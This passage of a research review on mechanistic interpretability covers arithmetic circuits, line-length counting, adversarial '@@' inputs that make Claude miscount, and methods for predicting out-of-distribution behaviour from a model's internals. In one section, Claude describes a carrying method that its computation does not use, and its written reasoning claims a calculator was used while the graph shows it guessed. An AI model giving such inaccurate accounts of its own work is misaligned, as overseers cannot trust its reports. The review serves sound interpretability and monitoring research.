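ends in 6 + ends in 9    -->  sum ends in 5   --+
```

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. Neither path gives the answer alone.

The feature for "ends in 6 + ends in 9" is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 + ends in 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a reusable step for adding last digits, and doesn't just remember particular sums.

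### Different levels of the same calculation

These accounts seem to conflict largely because they describe different levels, and a single model could fit all three. A neuron for "the result lies between 150 and 180" responds to one stretch of the helix, and a neuron for even numbers responds to one side of the period-2 circle. Claude's last-digit path handles the same information as a period-10 circle, while its rough-size path needs only an approximate position on the line.

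*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct link between neurons and circles. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2% of that layer's total, that can be grouped by period. The outputs of the neurons in each group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle of that period. Removing all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. Two of the 28 represent whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them made the model give more probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. A neuron that seems to follow an isolated rule can therefore be part of a systematic calculation.

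The same study shows that a language model may not use the algorithm that small networks would suggest. Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, as 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not add modulo 12, even though months repeat every 12 and it represents them in a circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. They did the same with month questions that the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and the right sum appeared in 63% of cases. Many of these errors must therefore arise in the conversion to a month.

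Researchers still disagree about how general the method is. A clock works the same way for every pair of numbers, but a collection of rules can have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that stay inactive on some problems their rule covers. They also found that, for each of the four arithmetic operations, about 45% of the important neurons were specific to that operation. The helix works less well beyond addition and subtraction. For division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, it restored less of the answer than the standard compression did.

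*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that language models use both orderly circuits and crude heuristics, running side by side. This fits the evidence on arithmetic better than the view that they use only one or the other, but it leaves open which mechanism determines a given answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in these models as an open problem.

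### What the model says it did

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. The reply is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying step, but the rough-size path would make one unnecessary.

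Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the school method. It learned to add through whatever weight changes improved its predictions, and nothing required its explanation to match its method. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes another case from the same research, in which the model's written reasoning mentioned using a calculator while the graph indicated that it had guessed.

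A later paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), suggests why such reports can miss the method. It describes a small set of representations in Claude, called the "J-space", that the model can put into words. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the J-space for multi-step reasoning but not for most of what it does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. With the J-space blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. If Claude adds two-digit numbers outside the J-space, it has little information about its method to report when asked.

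### Keeping track of line length

Researchers have also found orderly geometry in tasks other than arithmetic. Lines in emails, source code and scanned articles often break at a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model must count characters, but it receives only tokens, with no information about their length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

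In the paper's main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. The word "tin" would fit, since it would bring the line to only 46.

Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the character count. Each head roughly estimates it from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and corrects the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. Their combined estimate is more accurate than any single head's.

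The researchers averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. On a straight line, 150 counts would be either too close together to distinguish or spread over an enormous range. A curve can keep them apart without taking up 150 dimensions. A probe that assumed a straight line still explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, so someone who relied on it would have misunderstood the representation.

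To detect the end of a line, the model compares the current character count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the line breaks. "Boundary heads" make this comparison with their query and key matrices, which rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. With a limit of 50, for example, a head might attend most strongly to the previous line break at a count of 45. The same rotation works for other widths. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the limit. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

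Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by replacing the model's representation of the count with the average representation for another count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model predicted a line break. Llama-3.1-8B has a similar curve. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained that model to bring its curve closer to an ideal shape. This reduced its average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3, although the training never used the correct breaks.

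### An input designed to mislead

Gurnee and colleagues then used their account to look for an input that would make the model miscount. They checked what else the counting heads do and found that, in listings of changes to code, some attend to the marker "@@" instead of the previous line break. If the same marker appeared in ordinary prose, the heads might attend to it there too and make the model miscount.

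The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the marker as well as the line break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a new line, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original. The marker also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was longer.

The researchers tested whether any stray symbols would have this effect by putting 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a new line only moderately, and a new line usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly symbols from code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to lower it more.

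Researchers found the misleading input by studying the heads, which is stronger evidence for their account than explaining behaviour they had already seen. From this account, they could predict which kind of input would mislead the model, but not how large the effect would be.

### How much remains unexplained

Gurnee and colleagues list several open questions, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token. Line breaking is also a favourable case to study, since the model does it well and researchers can easily calculate the right count.

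Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model imitates the original's perceptrons imperfectly. It also takes its attention patterns from the original, so the graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers must also prune the graphs to make them readable, which removes more of the computation.

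*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reported that reading an attribution graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do part of this work by sorting the features into meaningful groups. On two-step questions about capitals, the model found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, and the researchers then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically. Automatic annotation makes it practical to study many more prompts, but it can't recover anything the graphs leave out.

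Todd and colleagues found that number circles do not fully explain how a language model adds months, even though this case is well studied. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.3% of their questions, many of which had offsets of several years. They trained it to make these circles more regular, without training it on the answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the answers. When they copied the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the activity along the 16 directions in which it had changed most recovered most of the improvement. The training had therefore changed something else, outside the circles, that the model needs to find the right month.

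## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a network's internals

Gurnee and colleagues used their account of one circuit to find stray symbols that make a language model miscount the length of a line. A more systematic test is to examine many networks on familiar inputs only, predict how each will behave on unfamiliar ones, and count how many predictions are right. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues ran this test on 270 small transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025).

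### Two rules for parentheses

Each transformer read a string of up to 40 parentheses and labelled it true or false. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

| String | Openings minus closings so far | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
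|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False |

The training strings all resembled the first two rows, where the rules agree. Every network correctly labelled at least 99% of new strings of this kind. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like the third row, where the rules disagree.

The networks fell into three clusters on these strings. One followed the counting rule. Another mostly followed the nesting rule, though only three networks rejected all 1,000 strings. The 18 networks in the third cluster accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis, so they reject `))((`, as the nesting rule does, but accept `())(`, as the counting rule does.

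The first-symbol heuristic would get only about 75% of the training strings right, so the 18 networks can't have been relying on it for those strings. Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from a circuit that forms early in training, which the network later learns to suppress on familiar inputs but not on new ones. Their evidence is that many one-layer networks that ended up counting seemed to go through a first-symbol phase earlier, and that the heuristic survived only in networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded weights. They did not trace the circuit, so the explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, a circuit with no visible effect on familiar inputs can determine the network's answers on new ones.

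Depth and weight decay strongly affected which rule a network learned. One-layer networks never learned nesting. With weight decay they all learned to count, and without it 18 of 30 used the first symbol. Two-layer networks tended towards nesting more than three-layer ones did. Weight decay strengthened that tendency in two-layer networks but pushed three-layer networks towards counting. Chance also mattered, as in earlier studies of random seeds. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could shift a network's accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

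### Attention patterns as a forecast

A network gives its answer at a marker that follows the last parenthesis. Li and colleagues examined where each attention head attends from that marker. They call a position a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point, as at the first three positions of `))((`. A head is "hierarchical" if its attention cleanly separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

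Nearly all of these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends more to positions that resemble the last one, so it attends more to violations if the string ends on one and to the other positions if it doesn't. Sign-matching heads were much more common.

A network that distinguishes violations on familiar strings has information that is needed to apply the nesting rule but not the counting rule. The researchers therefore expected such networks to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed it on more than half of the new strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the forecast missed them.

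To compare this forecast with others, the researchers used AUC-ROC. Here it is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network that doesn't nest. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They tested each forecast on networks they had not used to fit it:

| Information used | Networks split at random | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
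|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the split was random, forecasts from the training settings were better than forecasts from the networks' internals. In the last column, the forecasts from internals were better, but the comparison is uneven because all the networks in each of those tests had the same depth and weight decay. The forecast from settings could therefore use only width, which made no significant difference. The figure of 0.73 is more useful than this comparison because it shows that the heads can help distinguish networks of the same design, though not reliably.

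The researchers found a similar pattern in 79 larger transformers trained to turn statements into questions. Qin and colleagues had also seen networks split between two rules on this task. The grammatical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The other rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main verb's, so both rules worked.

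Here the predictive heads attended to the main auxiliary just before the network produced the question. Of the 59 networks with such a head, about 45 favoured the grammatical rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. These networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, so training settings can't explain the difference. The AUC-ROC was 0.76, close to the 0.73 for parenthesis networks with the same depth and weight decay.

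### Heads that weaken the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head in a parenthesis network to spread its attention evenly, which removes the heads' attention patterns. In networks with violation-detecting heads, this weakened the nesting rule on new strings, as expected. In networks with sign-matching heads, it strengthened the rule. Removing the pattern from one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions. So although sign-matching heads tend to occur in networks that nest, they interfere with nesting.

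The researchers found this result when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. But when they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is what a forecaster can observe, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. One likely reason is that heads can change type. All the new strings end with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a sign-matching head should favour positions that aren't violations. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations instead.

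Ablating heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed accuracy on new strings a great deal. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so engineers can learn little about what a head does on new inputs by checking whether removing it harms accuracy on familiar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but fail on new ones.

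It is unclear why networks that learn a rule would also contain heads that obstruct it. The researchers conjecture that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a useful part that malfunctions on new strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers, because weight decay made such heads more common. In the question-forming networks, removing the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point. Those heads therefore predict the grammatical rule, but there is no sign that the networks rely on them to apply it.

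### Checking a language model's intermediate steps

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, take the opposite approach, basing their predictions on activity that has been shown to affect the answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict whether each of its answers would be correct.

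One task that Huang and colleagues studied is to decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier researchers had found that a language model solves it with two intermediate values. P is true if the price is above the lower limit, and Q is true if it is below the upper limit. The answer is yes only if both are true. Huang and colleagues first located P and Q by searching the model's activity for directions that act like them. Swapping the activity along such a direction between two prompts should change the answer as swapping P or Q would. They found both at the position of the item's price, P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12.

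Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then tests whether the model used these values to answer a new prompt. Suppose the new prompt asks whether an item that costs £12 is between £5 and £9, and the model wrongly answers yes:

1. Save the new prompt's activity at the location of Q. If the model reached "yes" by the known algorithm, this activity should mean that Q is true.
2. Choose a familiar prompt that the model answered correctly, such as whether an item that costs $8 is between $3 and $6. Here P is true and Q is false, so the model answers no.
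3. Run the familiar prompt again, replacing only its Q with the saved activity.
4. Check the answer. If the saved activity means "true", the answer should change to yes. If it stays no, the "yes" on the new prompt probably did not come from the known algorithm.
5. Repeat this with other familiar prompts, and do the same for P. The more often the results match expectations, the more likely it is that the answer to the new prompt is correct.

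In this example, the model may have stored the correct value of Q, that £12 is not below £9, and made its error in a later step. The swap would then leave the answer as "no" and reveal the error. If the model had instead stored the wrong value of Q, the swap would produce a "yes" and the method would not detect the error.

Another method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a probe to read P or Q from the same locations and treats the answer as doubtful if the probe's confidence in the value is low. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

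The researchers compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For the price task, these were the AUC-ROC values, now for ranking right answers above wrong ones, before and after a change of currency symbol:

| Method | Familiar prompts | New currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe for correctness, last word of prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
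| Probe for correctness, location of P and Q | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Ordinary probes did best on familiar prompts but much worse after a trivial change, so results on familiar prompts were a poor basis for choosing a method. Across five tasks with two changes each, counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods and came first in eight of the ten cases. However, when the model had to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, its confidence was a better predictor on longer passages, scoring 0.93 against 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

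All ten changes left the task the same, and the researchers needed a known algorithm to check against. For multiple-choice questions on subjects from algebra to law, they knew how the model selects one of the lettered options but not how it works out which is right. On these questions, counterfactual simulation predicted behaviour little better than the model's confidence did.

### Whether a forecast needs the right cause

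Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate how it will behave. Other features may accompany right answers for only one style of prompt. Their comparison of many locations in the model supports this. Many features predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did so on changed ones, and most of those had a causal effect on the answer.

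Li and colleagues reply, in effect, that a prediction needs only a reliable association. Geneticists have linked red hair to a person's response to painkillers without assuming that hair colour affects pain. Li and colleagues also point out that interventions can mislead. Editing one gene can trigger unrelated processes in a cell, and removing one part of a network may do something similar.

The two studies conflict less than these arguments suggest, because they predict different things. Li and colleagues compare networks, and a head can indicate which rule a network learned without helping to carry it out. Huang and colleagues compare a single model's answers to predict whether a known procedure worked each time, so it makes sense to check the procedure's steps.

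Researchers can trust an association only after testing it on many networks whose behaviour on new inputs they already know. Training 270 networks for this purpose is practical for parenthesis networks but not for large language models. The causal approach works on a single model, but someone must first work out that model's algorithm. Even then, activity that strongly affects the answer may be a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found this for some activity in early layers, probably because the model computes it equally well whether or not its final answer is right.

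A causal explanation can also be ambiguous in the same way that training data can. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. An experiment could show that a neuron makes the model choose masculine words, but not whether the neuron represents doctors or men. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a female doctor, and the training text contains no female doctors. They conclude that explanations should have to predict behaviour as well as hold up under interventions. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including probes and attention patterns, yet meets their standards of being falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

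A third study, *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), combines the two approaches. It extracted the circuit that an image classifier uses for each class of object in different styles of picture. A classifier scores high if its circuit for, say, dogs stays similar across styles but differs from its circuits for other classes. Across 48 classifiers, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training. The best measure based on similarity of activity reached 0.58. This is good evidence that circuits contain useful information that activity alone can miss. But the result is still an association across a population of networks, and the score doesn't predict which pictures each network will get wrong.

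### Signs that an input is unfamiliar

Sometimes it would be enough to know that an input is unlike the training data, so that a person can check the model's answer. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, look for such inputs with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few features chosen out of thousands. They expected unusual inputs to activate more features, or to produce activity that the autoencoder rebuilds poorly.

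Researchers trained a small language model on simple children's stories with no spelling mistakes so they could be sure which inputs were unfamiliar. When they put a typo in every word, the text activated nearly 30% more features than the clean version. Typos in exam questions also increased the number of active features in Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when only 5% of the words had typos.

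The researchers combine both signs in an "energy" score:

energy = (rebuilding error / typical error) + sum of *z* × log((1 − *p*)/*p*)

The sum runs over all features, where *z* is how strongly a feature is active and *p* is the share of training examples that activate it. Rare features raise the score most: a feature active in half the training examples adds nothing, while one active in 1% adds about 4.6 for each unit of strength. In the small model, the average score was 528 for clean text and 569 when half the words had typos. When a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text, so a single score can't always distinguish the two.

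*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) found a related effect in image networks, where pictures from outside the training classes, such as microscope images, produced less consistent activity than pictures of cats or cars.

Such signs can indicate that a model might fail, but they can't predict its output. A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and it may fail on one whose parts all look ordinary. The string `))((` contains only familiar symbols, and knowing that it is unusual wouldn't show whether a network counts brackets or tracks how they nest. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) addresses that question more directly. It compares how an output depends on the weights with how outputs on a trusted set of examples depend on them, and flags outputs that seem to come from a different mechanism. This could reveal that the network has changed algorithms,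 but it wouldn't predict what the new algorithm will do.

### Forecasts made before the answers are known

Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues could see how their networks behaved on new inputs while developing their methods. A forecast is more convincing if the forecaster can't see the results first. A competition announced in July 2026 tests forecasts about capable models this way, using problems that the organisers keep secret. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ask entrants to predict from a model's internals whether it will still answer an olympiad problem correctly after the problem is changed. In preliminary tests on one model, an ordinary probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

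In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe a contest entry from November. They use a probe to estimate, from a model's activity, how long the model is likely to reason about a problem, and they predict that answers to easier problems are more robust. On the hidden validation cases, the entry was right on 10 of 14 for small models and 14 of 21 in the main contest. Giving each model the same prediction every time would have scored 9 and 12, only one or two fewer.

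The relation between difficulty and robustness was also specific to the competition. On another collection of problems, answers to harder problems were more robust. The researchers attribute this to the kinds of changes made to the problems. In the competition, the change that most often decided the label was an added premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is to say there is no solution. The label therefore mostly records whether a model detects contradictions, which the probe does not measure.

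One of their failed methods had an AUC-ROC of 0.87 on the data available beforehand but was right on only 4 of the 14 hidden cases. They also preregistered a test of whether the model uses the direction that their probe reads. Pushing the model's activity along that direction changed the probe's reading but not how long the model reasoned. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a larger push might have had an effect, but for now the probe is a predictor with no demonstrated causal role.

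Unlike most earlier tests, the competition uses capable models and keeps the results hidden. But its entrants choose between two outcomes defined by the organisers, and know which kinds of change to expect. Li and colleagues knew the counting and nesting rules before they looked for heads, though they found the first-symbol heuristic only when they ran the networks on new strings. None of these studies has examined a capable model without a list of candidate rules and then published predictions of its answers on a new kind of input before running the model.
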